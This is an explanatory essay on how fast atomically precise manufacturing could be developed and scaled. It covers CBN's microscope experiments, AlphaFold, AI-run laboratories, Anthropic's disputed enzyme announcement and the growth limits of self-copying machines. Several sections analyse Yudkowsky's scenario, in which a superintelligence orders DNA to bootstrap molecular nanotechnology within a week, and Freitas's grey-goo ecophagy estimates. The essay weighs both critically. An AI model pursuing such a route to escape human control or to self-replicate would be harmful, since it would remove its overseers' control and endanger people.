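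Much of this time goes on checking. Skipping the images between approaches would save most of it, but the depth of the reaction varies between attempts. Approaching too deeply can cause damage, and without images the operator can't correct mistakes. Some steps are already fast. A voltage pulse that removes a hydrogen atom lasts a fiftieth of a second. The company has also sped up its preparations. Its earlier way of making a flat silicon tip inside the microscope took from a few hours to a month, whereas heating a pyramid takes minutes.

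AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such software could help further by choosing sites, assessing images and running overnight, but it would not by itself make the probe scan faster.

The supply of tools is another limit, because each carbon transfer uses up one tool molecule. One scanner in the company's experiments covers an area of 10 by 7 micrometres. It could reach about 7,000 molecules if they were spaced 100 nanometres apart to keep their images from overlapping. For a million transfers, the operator would have to move to a new area more than 140 times. This would be inconvenient but wouldn't prevent the work, and Drexler's proposed factory would avoid the problem by recharging its tools.

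### Who has checked the results

So far CBN is reporting on its own work. Everyone who wrote the June preprint works or used to work for the company, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, and they declare that they have filed patents. They have not made their data public because the company considers it intellectual property, though academics may ask for it. They also mention that they asked Microsoft Copilot to simulate peer reviewers' comments.

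Peer review was under way by 2026. The company's abstract for that year's EIPBN nanofabrication conference lists its two preprints from August and December 2025 as "submitted for peer review". *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), the abstract of a talk in Ottawa that June, calls the work "recently published", which may refer only to the preprint. In July, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still described the carbon study as "pre-publication".

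No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments. One could try, because the December preprint explains how to make the probes and prepare the surfaces, and the company's chemists have described how to make the molecules. Until one does, the evidence that the transfers happened is stronger than the evidence for the exact yields. The images repeatedly show the same changes, but the yields also depend on which attempts the company counted and how it classified unclear results. The company openly reported failures, such as removing ten hydrogen atoms from the wrong place, which counts in its favour.

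### Machines of DNA and protein

The other route, which Drexler proposed in 1981, starts in water. In DNA origami, chemists fold a DNA strand of about 7,000 units into a chosen shape by adding short strands that bind to particular parts of it. Shvydun and colleagues list boxes, gears and rotors made of DNA. A flat DNA sheet of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres has about 200 points where a chemist can attach a chosen molecule.

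That is one point for every 40 to 50 square nanometres. The silicon surface in CBN's experiments has one atom for every 0.15 square nanometres, so it has about 300 times as many sites in the same area. But DNA machines assemble themselves, and even a very small batch contains about a trillion copies. A microscope that needed an hour for each nine-pair X would take over a hundred million years to make that many. With so many copies, a chemist can also tolerate a poor yield if the good ones can be separated from the bad.

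Chemists can already control some of these machines from outside, making them change shape by adding another strand of DNA or by changing the acidity, temperature or light. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long. The protein scenario needs a crude molecular device that responds to outside instructions, and in this limited sense such devices exist. But the device must also build something better, and a DNA arm is much too soft to place atoms.

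The formula for thermal shaking shows by how much. DNA's stiffness is usually given as its persistence length *P*, the distance over which heat noticeably bends it, which is about 50 nanometres for a double helix. For an arm of length *L* held at one end, the stiffness is 3*k*<sub>B</sub>*TP*/*L*³, so the typical error at the tip is:

*x*<sub>rms</sub> = √(*L*³ / 3*P*)

A single helix 25 nanometres long would miss its target by about 10 nanometres. A bundle of helices forty times as stiff would still miss by 1.6 nanometres, ten times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Drexler's arm must stay within about a hundredth of a nanometre of its target.

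Protein machines in cells, such as ribosomes and enzymes, are soft too, but they don't need a stiff arm because they hold the reacting molecules in a close-fitting pocket. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built protein axles and rotors in 2022, although only random thermal motion turns them. Designers are also learning to make close-fitting pockets. In 2025 the laboratory published new computer-designed enzymes that split a class of molecules called esters. Unlike the DNA arm, these enzymes break covalent bonds. But each enzyme repeats one reaction, while a ribosome follows instructions that determine what it adds next. Nobody has yet designed from scratch a protein machine that can do that, let alone one that builds in diamond.

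The two routes would be hard to combine, because DNA and most proteins need water to hold their working shape, while CBN's tools need a vacuum. The bare carbon atoms on those tools would react with water almost at once.

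## Whether intelligence can replace experiments

Engineers design something, make it, test it and use the result to design the next version. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree mainly about how many successive rounds of physical testing a much better designer would still need to get from today's laboratories to a molecular factory. A thousand designs tested at the same time count as one round.

Nobody has a good estimate of that number. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AIs might become, but have barely considered how difficult particular technologies would be for them to develop. It proposes that researchers pick one technology, assume how many AI workers there are and how fast they work, and estimate how long the work would take.

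Even when a theory is sound, putting it into practice can take a lot of trial and error. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, and Epoch AI notes that the first rocket got there 41 years later. Its builders didn't need any new laws of physics, but they did have to test many rockets that failed.

### Fifty rounds of a week each

Suppose a project needs 50 one-week rounds of experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. It takes 50 weeks, not counting time spent thinking. A better mind could shorten it by needing fewer rounds, making each round faster, or running several at once.

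It needs fewer rounds if it can predict some of the results and skip those tests. If it skips 40 of the 50, the project takes ten weeks. But the predictions have to be very reliable, because an error in any skipped round spoils the rounds after it. If each prediction is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all 40 are right is only 13 percent. At 99 percent, it is 67 percent.

Rounds can get faster if much of each week is spent on deliveries, paperwork and waiting for a technician. If robots cut a round to one day, 50 rounds take just over seven weeks. Thinking harder doesn't shorten that day, because the chemistry itself takes that long.

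If the 50 rounds don't depend on one another, they can all run in parallel and finish in a week. If they do, running them in parallel means preparing for every result the mind might get. Suppose each round can turn out in ten ways. The mind can finish two rounds in a week with 11 experiments, by running this week's experiment together with ten versions of next week's. Finishing five rounds in a week takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 experiments, and finishing all 50 would take about 10⁴⁹. A mind that could narrow each round's possible results from ten to two would need only 31 experiments to finish five rounds, so a good predictor gets much more than a poor one out of a large laboratory.

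| Change | What it takes | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 rounds of a week | 50 weeks |
| Fewer rounds | Correctly predicting 40 results | 10 weeks |
| Faster rounds | One day per round | about 7 weeks |
| Parallel rounds | Five at a time, up to 11,111 experiments a week | 10 weeks |
| Fewer and faster | Ten rounds of a day | 10 days |
| All three | Ten rounds of a day, five at a time | 2 days |

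The one-week timeline in Yudkowsky's 2008 protein scenario is therefore arithmetically possible if all three gains are large. It is harder to achieve in the way he described, where the mind has no laboratory and orders its DNA from a company. If each order takes even three days to make and ship, only two rounds fit in a week.

Yudkowsky and Soares list more ways to save time in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their online supplement. A mind can replace a slow test with a quick one that is nearly as good. It can combine several questions in one complicated experiment and untangle the answers afterwards, which is worthwhile if the extra thinking is easy. It can order a single bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. Or it can build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses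 is right. Engineers already do some of this for space probes, which are too expensive to launch by trial and error. But a probe that works on its first launch does so after many rounds of tests on its parts on the ground.

Two of Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less persuasive. The Human Genome Project was due to take 15 years and finished two years early, after better methods mapped most of the genome in the last two years. Talented people removed a bottleneck, but the project's total time fell by only 13 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that careful thinkers could tell before the eclipse observations of 1919 that Einstein's theory of gravity was right, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. This shows that old data can settle a question about a law of nature, but the designer of a molecular factory already knows the laws.

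### Where simulation replaces a trial, and where it fails

Since the physical laws are known and computing power is cheap, a designer can test ideas in software first. Materials researchers routinely run a rough calculation on thousands of candidates, discard most of them, run a slower, more accurate calculation on the rest, and make only the few that pass both. The rough calculation doesn't have to be very accurate to save a great deal of laboratory work.

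Drexler's machinery suits this approach better than proteins do, because its parts are stiff and dry and each reaction involves few atoms. Some of the designs are also small. The arm in *Nanosystems* has 4 million atoms, but according to *If Anyone Builds It*, a later atom-by-atom sketch of a similar device used only 2,596.

Even so, nobody can solve the equations exactly for something that size. Describing *N* electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10³ᴺ numbers, which is 10³⁰ for the ten electrons of a single water molecule. Chemists therefore use approximations, most often density functional theory, whose computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes a minute, one for 10,000, roughly the number of bonding electrons in a 2,500-atom device, takes a million minutes, or nearly two years. Larger computers and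 better algorithms reduce the time, but the answer is still approximate.

Small errors in a calculated energy barrier can greatly change the predicted lifetime of a site. The transition state formula used earlier for surface atoms predicts that a site with a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts lasts about 50,000 years at room temperature. Common approximations can be wrong by a few tenths of an electronvolt, and if the true barrier is 1.2, the site lasts about six months. The designer can allow for this by requiring a calculated barrier of 2 electronvolts, so that the site lasts more than 100 million years even if the true barrier is 1.7.

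A safety margin of this kind works when only one thing can go wrong, but it helps less when two outcomes compete and their energies are close. CBN's calculations for its first tool on bare silicon slightly favoured the carbon staying on the tool, and it took an experiment to show that the carbon usually came off.

A simulation can also start from the wrong conditions. The designer has to specify which atoms are present and where, but microscopists often don't know which atoms are at the tip of their probe. Even a perfect calculation that assumes a clean tip won't predict how a dirty one behaves. More intelligence helps here only if some existing measurement contains the missing information.

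Rare faults are also hard to find by simulation. Simulations of moving atoms advance in steps of about a femtosecond, and *Conformational ensembles for protein structure prediction* puts their usual limit at about a microsecond of simulated time. Drexler's arm would take that long to place one atom. To see a fault that happens once in 100 million placements, a designer would have to simulate about 100 million placements, which a single real arm would complete in under two minutes. The designer can instead calculate the odds of a particular fault directly, but has to think of the fault first.

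### AlphaFold as a test of the 2008 scenario

The scenario begins with a mind that learns to predict how proteins fold. The order of a protein's amino acids largely determines the shape it folds into. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet released.

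*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold predicted the position of a protein's backbone with a median error of 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 0.28 nanometres for the next best method. For most single proteins, AlphaFold came close to the accuracy of experiments.

Yudkowsky took AlphaFold 2 as a point in his favour. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without computers the size of planets, and says he has heard this less since its release. The critics were indeed wrong to assume that an unsolved problem was unsolvable. A program on ordinary hardware can now predict in minutes or hours a structure that used to take a laboratory months to determine, and it learned to do so from data that had been public for years.

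People who side with Kelly or Amodei can point out that AlphaFold learned from about 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had already worked out. At a year of work for each, that is 100,000 years of laboratory work. Attempts to predict structures from physics alone had gone badly. Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating the forces took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and that the models of those forces weren't accurate enough. According to *Starting at Go*, an article on the history of the problem, researchers had begun turning from pure physics to statistics by around 2010.

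Both readings are fair, and together they suggest that a clever program can replace new experiments when there is a large archive of old ones. The archive for mechanosynthesis is tiny. The largest study of placing carbon, by CBN, reports 351 attempts. But chemists can calculate the properties of small clusters of carbon and hydrogen quite accurately, so a designer of diamond-like parts could produce much of the training data on a computer, which wasn't practical for folded proteins in water.

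AlphaFold also shows that a successful prediction can get details wrong. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with experimental maps of 102 proteins, including the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and determine most of its chemical behavior. In the regions where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident, 20 percent of the side chains had a different shape from the one in the published structure, and 7 percent clearly contradicted the data. When experimenters crystallize the same protein in two different ways, the figures are 6 and 2 percent. AlphaFold got side chains that biologists had identified as important to the protein's function wrong just as often as the rest.

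Even in the regions AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence, a tenth of the backbone positions were off by more than 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than a carbon–carbon bond. An error of that size matters little for identifying a protein's family, but it could stop an enzyme from working.

Machines also have to move, and AlphaFold mostly predicts one stable shape. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, gives the example of adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens and closes as it works, for which AlphaFold predicts only the closed form. AlphaFold has also had trouble predicting how proteins fit together. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* cites a study in which a version built for this task got only 43 percent of complexes right. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is much better at predicting how proteins combine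 with DNA and small molecules, though *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* reports that predictions for RNA have been less successful than those for proteins.

Still, DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins, and by its own count 2 million researchers have used them. Experimenters were among the first to benefit. Turning X-ray measurements into a structure requires a rough model to start from, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold supplied one after every known structure had failed as a starting model. So the program sped up many experiments and made some unnecessary.

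No programmable protein machine followed in the next six years, although Yudkowsky had allowed about a week to get from mastering folding to molecular nanotechnology. This does not refute him, because he assumed a mind far beyond human ability that could also design proteins for particular jobs. But it does show that predicting protein structures was a smaller part of the problem than a reader of the 2008 chapter might suppose.

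### How often designed proteins work

A designer has to solve the reverse problem of finding a chain that folds into a shape that does a given job. The success rate is the share of designs that do the job when made and tested, so it is the most direct available measure of how much testing a better designer needs.

The largest improvement has been in binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Before 2023 David Baker's laboratory usually had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target, and well under 1 percent worked. In 2023 it published RFdiffusion, a program that generates protein shapes much as image generators make pictures. The laboratory tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent of them bound. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProteo had success rates from 9 to 88 percent on seven targets and failed completely on another. The rates reported in 2025 for another program,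 BindCraft, ranged from 10 to 100 percent and averaged about 46.

Enzymes are harder to design, because they have to bind a molecule and then change it. In 2023 Baker's laboratory designed enzymes that give off light when they react with a certain chemical. Three of the first 7,648 designs did so. The laboratory applied what it learned to enzymes for a related chemical, and two of 46 designs worked. For the ester-splitting enzymes of 2025, it tested more than 300 designs over several rounds.

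If a share *p* of designs work, testing *n* of them gives at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column below gives the *n* at which this probability reaches 95 percent.

| Task | Share that worked | Designs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light-emitting enzyme, first attempt | 0.04% | about 7,600 |
| Light-emitting enzyme, second attempt | 4% | about 70 |
| Binder, RFdiffusion | 19% | 15 |
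| Binder, BindCraft | 46% | 5 |

These are averages, and a difficult target can need many more. A rate based on two successes in 46 is also very rough. But the trend for binders is what Yudkowsky would predict, and the improvement took only a few years. A laboratory can test a hundred designs at once, so finding a binder now often takes a single round.

A machine is harder to make than a binder because its parts have to work together. Suppose a device needs ten different proteins, and 19 percent of the designs for each one work. If a chemist can test each part separately, 950 designs, 95 for each part, will almost certainly include a working version of all ten. Assembling them takes at least one more round of experiments. If the parts can be tested only in the finished device, a given set of ten has about a one in 16 million chance of all working. The number of rounds therefore depends partly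 on whether the designer is intelligent enough to find a machine whose parts can be tested one at a time.

The people who run these tests also chose tasks that their programs had some hope of doing. Sticking to a target is about the simplest thing a protein can do. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes a more impressive result, a newly designed enzyme that finds and cuts DNA, but the enzyme belongs to a natural family whose members already do that. Nobody has made a programmable builder, so there is no success rate for designing them.

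### Laboratories and microscopes run by AI

Automated laboratories mostly make each round of experiments faster and allow more experiments per round. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool let a wheeled robot work in an ordinary laboratory for eight days, looking for a mixture that would produce hydrogen from water faster. The robot had ten ingredients or conditions to adjust. It carried out 688 experiments, used each batch of results to choose the next, and found a mixture that produced hydrogen six times as fast as the one it started with.

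In a larger test in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making protein outside living cells. The model tried about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the companies reported a 40 percent cut in cost. That is about 6,000 mixtures a round, more than any chemist would attempt by hand. But improving a recipe whose ingredients were already familiar still took six rounds of experiments and a good deal of human help in preparing and loading materials.

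Running experiments faster helps little if the laboratory misreads the results. In 2023 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalyzed the data with colleagues and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In many cases the software had mistaken a known, disordered compound for a new, ordered one. If each of 50 rounds of experiments depended on the one before, an error like that in round three could waste the remaining 47.

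Most laboratory work is also more varied than mixing liquids or heating powders. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN, in a report Scripps News ran as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Many of the tasks in building a first molecular factory would be of that kind.

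AI has made less progress in controlling the microscopes that move atoms. In 2020 researchers at Jülich in Germany had a program learn to peel single molecules off a silver surface. Nobody could calculate the right path for the microscope's tip in advance, and the microscope couldn't image the molecule as it lifted, so the program learned by trial and error. It used its failures to build a rough model of the surface, and practised on that model between attempts so that it needed fewer real ones.

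Two years later a group at Aalto University in Finland trained a program to push silver atoms to chosen sites on a silver surface. It learned the task in about a day and then arranged 42 atoms into a regular pattern without help. Silver atoms slide fairly easily on silver, whereas CBN's operators have to break and make strong bonds. The Oak Ridge system of 2026 also moves whole molecules. No published system appears to have run a long sequence of covalent reactions by itself, although each reaction in CBN's procedure ends with an image that a program could in principle assess.

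For the 50-week project, such software would mainly shorten the rounds. A program that works through the night might do three times as much in a week as an operator on day shifts. It could also collect records of thousands of attempts, which mechanosynthesis now lacks, and a later program might learn from these to predict results and skip rounds.

### The enzyme system Anthropic announced

On 23 September 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a result that seemed to bear directly on his argument with Yudkowsky. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory and credited its AI model, Claude, with a discovery made under "only high-level direction from our scientists".

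The scientists had told Claude to search a database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 genes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and picked 20. One copy noticed a regularly repeating stretch of DNA beside one of the genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the system that biologists use to edit genes. Anthropic said that such a search would take an expert weeks or months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, so the company claims only that the wider system, which it named ART, is new.

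The laboratory work was modest. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the company's scientists first looked at data from an experiment another group had published in 2022 and saw that the repeats give rise to many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and found the small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

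Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing. His objection became public in a New York Times article, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. He had worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

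Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. Mestre told CNN that he cannot show that Anthropic took anything, and that he thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human guidance than the announcement implied. In the same report, Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made the related point that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

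The dispute affects whether the 21 hours are good evidence of how fast an AI can discover something. If Claude found the pattern unaided, it did in a day what had taken a specialist group much longer, using data that anyone could have examined. That would be an example of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that old observations often contain the answer already. If the model had absorbed Mestre's drafts, or if the scientists' instructions pointed towards the find, the 21 hours are weak evidence of an AI's speed. No outsider can settle this without records of the training data and the instructions.

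On either account, the fast part was searching existing records. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Mestre's group has studied the enzymes for four years, and as of October 2026 nobody had shown what ART does. Anthropic's scientists now have to find out through experiments, whose pace is limited by how fast bacteria grow.

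## How fast molecular machines could multiply

In warm broth, *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, far faster than any factory could copy itself. Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that an artificial machine could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The paper is mainly about the danger of "ecophagy", his word for machines eating the living world, but many of its calculations apply to any machines that copy themselves. Such machines would multiply quickly because small parts finish a motion sooner than large ones, and because the copies would make copies of their own.

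### Why small machines work quickly

A material can bear only so much force per square millimetre, so a machine half the size in every dimension can exert a quarter of the force. But it has an eighth of the mass, so it can accelerate at twice the rate. Because it also has half as far to move, it reaches the same speed and finishes in half the time. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) applies this rule to the devices that a fast computer would control. Many of them respond in a time proportional to their size, so smaller ones can better keep up with a fast controller.

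A factory robot with a metre-long arm might make one move a second. Drexler's arm is ten million times shorter, so if moves per second increase in proportion as the arm shrinks, it could make ten million a second. He assumes only a million. The time a machine takes to handle its own weight in parts also shrinks in proportion to its length, which is why one of Binder's readers expected a miniature economy to double in weeks.

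Freitas based his copying time on the number of atoms in an assembler. He estimates that one with two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer needs at least 70 million atoms. Two arms that each place a million atoms a second would build a copy in 35 seconds, and he allows about 100 seconds.

The drawback of this speed is heat. Friction between sliding surfaces depends on their area, so each halving of size doubles the heat per kilogram. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) gives a figure of about a megawatt per kilogram for working machinery such as manipulator arms. Drexler's factory could operate with about two grams of arms, which would give off roughly two kilowatts. That is the same order of magnitude as the 1.1 kilowatts Drexler calculated for the whole factory.

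Freitas also considers arms that move a hundred times faster and copy the machine in about a second. He thinks this is probably unachievable, because the extra heat would damage the machinery and cause errors. Drexler calculated that a tiny force sensor gives a false reading 0.2 percent of the time at room temperature, but 16 percent at 1,000 kelvin.

### What bacteria prove

Bacteria show that it is physically possible for a machine a micron or two long to take in small molecules, follow stored instructions and copy itself completely in 20 minutes. Freitas's figure of 100 seconds is only about 12 times faster.

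Bacteria, like other living cells, are poor evidence of how fast dry, diamond-like machinery could multiply. They also make little except more bacteria, whereas a molecular factory has to make other things too. Freitas points out that the fastest-multiplying bacteria digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

Bacteria don't keep doubling every 20 minutes for long, either. In a flask, they run short of food or oxygen within hours. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if its descendants kept doubling at that rate, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

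### Sixty doublings

Growing from a trillionth of a gram to a tonne means multiplying the mass by 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 doublings. Another 20 turn the tonne into a million tonnes.

| Time per doubling | Example | To a tonne | From there to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Freitas's assembler | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Fast bacteria | 20 hours | 7 hours |
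| 1 hour | Drexler's factory | 2½ days | 20 hours |
| 1 day | Illustration | 2 months | 20 days |
| 1 year | Binder's economy | 60 years | 20 years |

The starting size matters a lot when doubling is slow. Of the first 60 doublings, about 50 are needed just to reach a kilogram. Those 50 take 17 hours at the bacterial rate but 50 years at Binder's. His economy skips them because it starts with existing factories.

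The one-hour figure comes from Freitas and Merkle, who reason that Drexler's factory could copy itself in the time it takes to make its own weight in products. Phoenix's cruder design would be slower. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, it makes 4 kilograms in three hours, and its fabricators and computers weigh up to 7 kilograms. At that rate, replacing them would take about five hours, not counting the walls and casing.

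These times assume that a new machine starts working only when it is complete. If every part started working as soon as it was ready, a factory that makes its own weight in an hour would double in about 42 minutes.

Freitas and Merkle warn that real machines would wear out or switch to other jobs. Wear has little effect on growth unless it is severe. If each machine fails after making two copies, the number of working machines still grows by 62 percent per round, so a doubling takes 1.4 rounds instead of one. If each makes three copies, a doubling takes 1.1 rounds, but if each makes only one, the population never grows.

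### Running out of power

Suppose a million tonnes of machines use 10 megajoules for each kilogram they build. To double in 20 minutes, they would need 10¹⁶ joules in 1,200 seconds, or about 8 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts.

Ten megajoules is only a round number, and published estimates differ by a factor of 5,000.

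| Estimate | Megajoules per kilogram | Power for the same doubling | Share of world energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, nearly reversible chemistry | 0.1 | 0.08 terawatts | 0.4% |
| Drexler's factory, waste heat only | 4 | 3.3 terawatts | 17% |
| Round number | 10 | 8 terawatts | 44% |
| Drexler, no special effort to save energy | 100 | 83 terawatts | 4.4 times |
| *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* | 500 | 420 terawatts | 22 times |

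Freitas uses 100 megajoules because he thinks early designs would waste a lot of energy and nobody knows how to build the nearly reversible kind. That seems the best choice for a first generation. Phoenix's figure of 500 megajoules is deliberately cautious, rounded up from his estimates for friction, chemistry and computing, which total about 300.

Even 19 terawatts overstates what is available, because only about 8 terawatts does useful work. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*, 86 percent of the total came from fossil fuels, which lose roughly two-thirds of their energy in combustion.

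In practice, the machines would run short of power long before they reached a million tonnes. If each kilogram takes 100 megajoules to build, a one-gigawatt power station can support at most 12 tonnes of machines doubling every 20 minutes. Beyond that, more machines can't raise output above 10 kilograms a second without more power stations. At that rate, a million tonnes takes more than three years.

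The machines might make their own power supply. Phoenix calculates that a square mile of desert receives more than 500 megawatts of sunlight on average. He thinks lightweight collectors could turn half of it into electricity and, within a few days, generate as much energy as it took to make them. If that takes three days and all the power goes into making more collectors, the supply doubles in about two days. This is a more realistic pace for a large system than 20 minutes, and still about 180 times faster than Binder's economy. Land would eventually run short too, since generating 83 terawatts would take about 860,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Turkey.

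### Feedstock and transport

Carbon is plentiful, but Drexler's designs also contain rarer elements. Freitas compares the composition of the designs with that of living things and rocks, and finds that sulphur is the element in shortest supply. The designs are 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body is only 0.2 percent. A machine copying itself from such material would have to process up to 41 times as much of it to get enough sulphur, so a 20-minute copying time could stretch to nearly 14 hours. A designer could avoid much of this delay by choosing parts that need less sulphur.

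A factory that uses purified chemicals depends instead on the chemical plants that make them. The world produces very roughly 200 million tonnes a year of ethylene, its most common organic chemical. A million tonnes of machines that doubled every 20 minutes would use up a year's production in about two and a half hours.

Freitas worked out a case in which exponential growth later slows down. He imagined machines about half a micron across that float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, they could block out the Sun in two days. After that, new machines would only shade others, so growth would slow, and using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days. The two-day figure excludes the time needed to spread around the world, which would be nearly four weeks from one place at a wind speed of 10 metres a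 second.

It may be impossible to build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone. Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed the paper online, doubted that anyone could, and observed in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that most of the larger designs include other elements.

Machines packed together face a different transport limit, which is the surface through which materials and power can enter. Freitas and Merkle point out that as a device gets bigger, its volume grows faster than this surface. A solid lump that takes in materials and power only at its surface adds layers at a steady rate, so its mass grows with the cube of time instead of exponentially.

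Cooling also gets harder, because a coolant pipe twice as long needs four times the pressure: the liquid has to flow twice as fast to carry off the heat, and it meets twice the resistance at any given speed. Phoenix solves this for his metre-wide factory, which gives off 200 kilowatts, by dividing it into eight slabs and cooling each one separately, but the pipes and pumps take up space and have to be built.

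### Heating the Earth

All the energy that machines use eventually becomes heat. Freitas calculated how long machines would take to convert all living matter, about 5 trillion tonnes, into copies of themselves if the Earth had to radiate that heat into space. He assumed that they had already converted half and calculated the time for the final doubling. Faster copying would release heat faster, and the Earth's surface would have to be hotter to radiate it.

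| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C, about 4 °C of warming in his model | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The early doublings could still be very fast. Freitas finds that if the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and the temperature limit is 27 °C, heat starts to slow them when their total mass reaches about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of the mass of living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months. He concludes that people who watched for the heat would have time to respond.

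Others thought Freitas had made the machines too wasteful. Finney complained that Freitas let the defenders inspect every cell on the planet but made the replicators they fought less efficient than green plants. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed with Finney. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned the assumption that waste heat would hold the machines back by forcing them to run hotter.

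The comparison with plants is less damaging than it sounds. Freitas says that plants need about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, but a kilogram of carbon in sugar stores about 40. His figure is therefore roughly the energy that plants store, and it leaves out the much larger amount they lose as heat. Still, the table shows that efficiency matters a great deal, since a design that needed close to 0.1 megajoules would remove most of the delay Freitas was counting on.

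Ordinary industry would be far from reaching the climate limit. In Freitas's model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, one degree of warming takes about 2,500 terawatts of extra heat. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, that could build nearly 800 billion tonnes of products a year, several times the weight of everything people now mine and harvest. Machines that ran on sunlight would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

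### Factories that can't live in the wild

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People came to call this the grey goo problem. He and Phoenix later argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. The machines in a nanofactory can be fixed in place and unable to feed on natural materials. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), an article about the paper, Drexler wrote that systems without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient.

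Freitas's own assembler illustrates why. Its two arms account for only 8 million of its 70 million atoms, and most of the rest is structure, power supply and control. A factory can share much of that equipment among many arms, and it doesn't need the chemistry to digest whatever material surrounds it.

Phoenix and Drexler's argument removes a danger but still allows exponential growth, because one nanofactory could make the parts of another. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, expects nanofactories to cut the doubling time of capital to "mere days or less". But a person or robot would have to install each new factory and connect it to power, chemicals and cooling.

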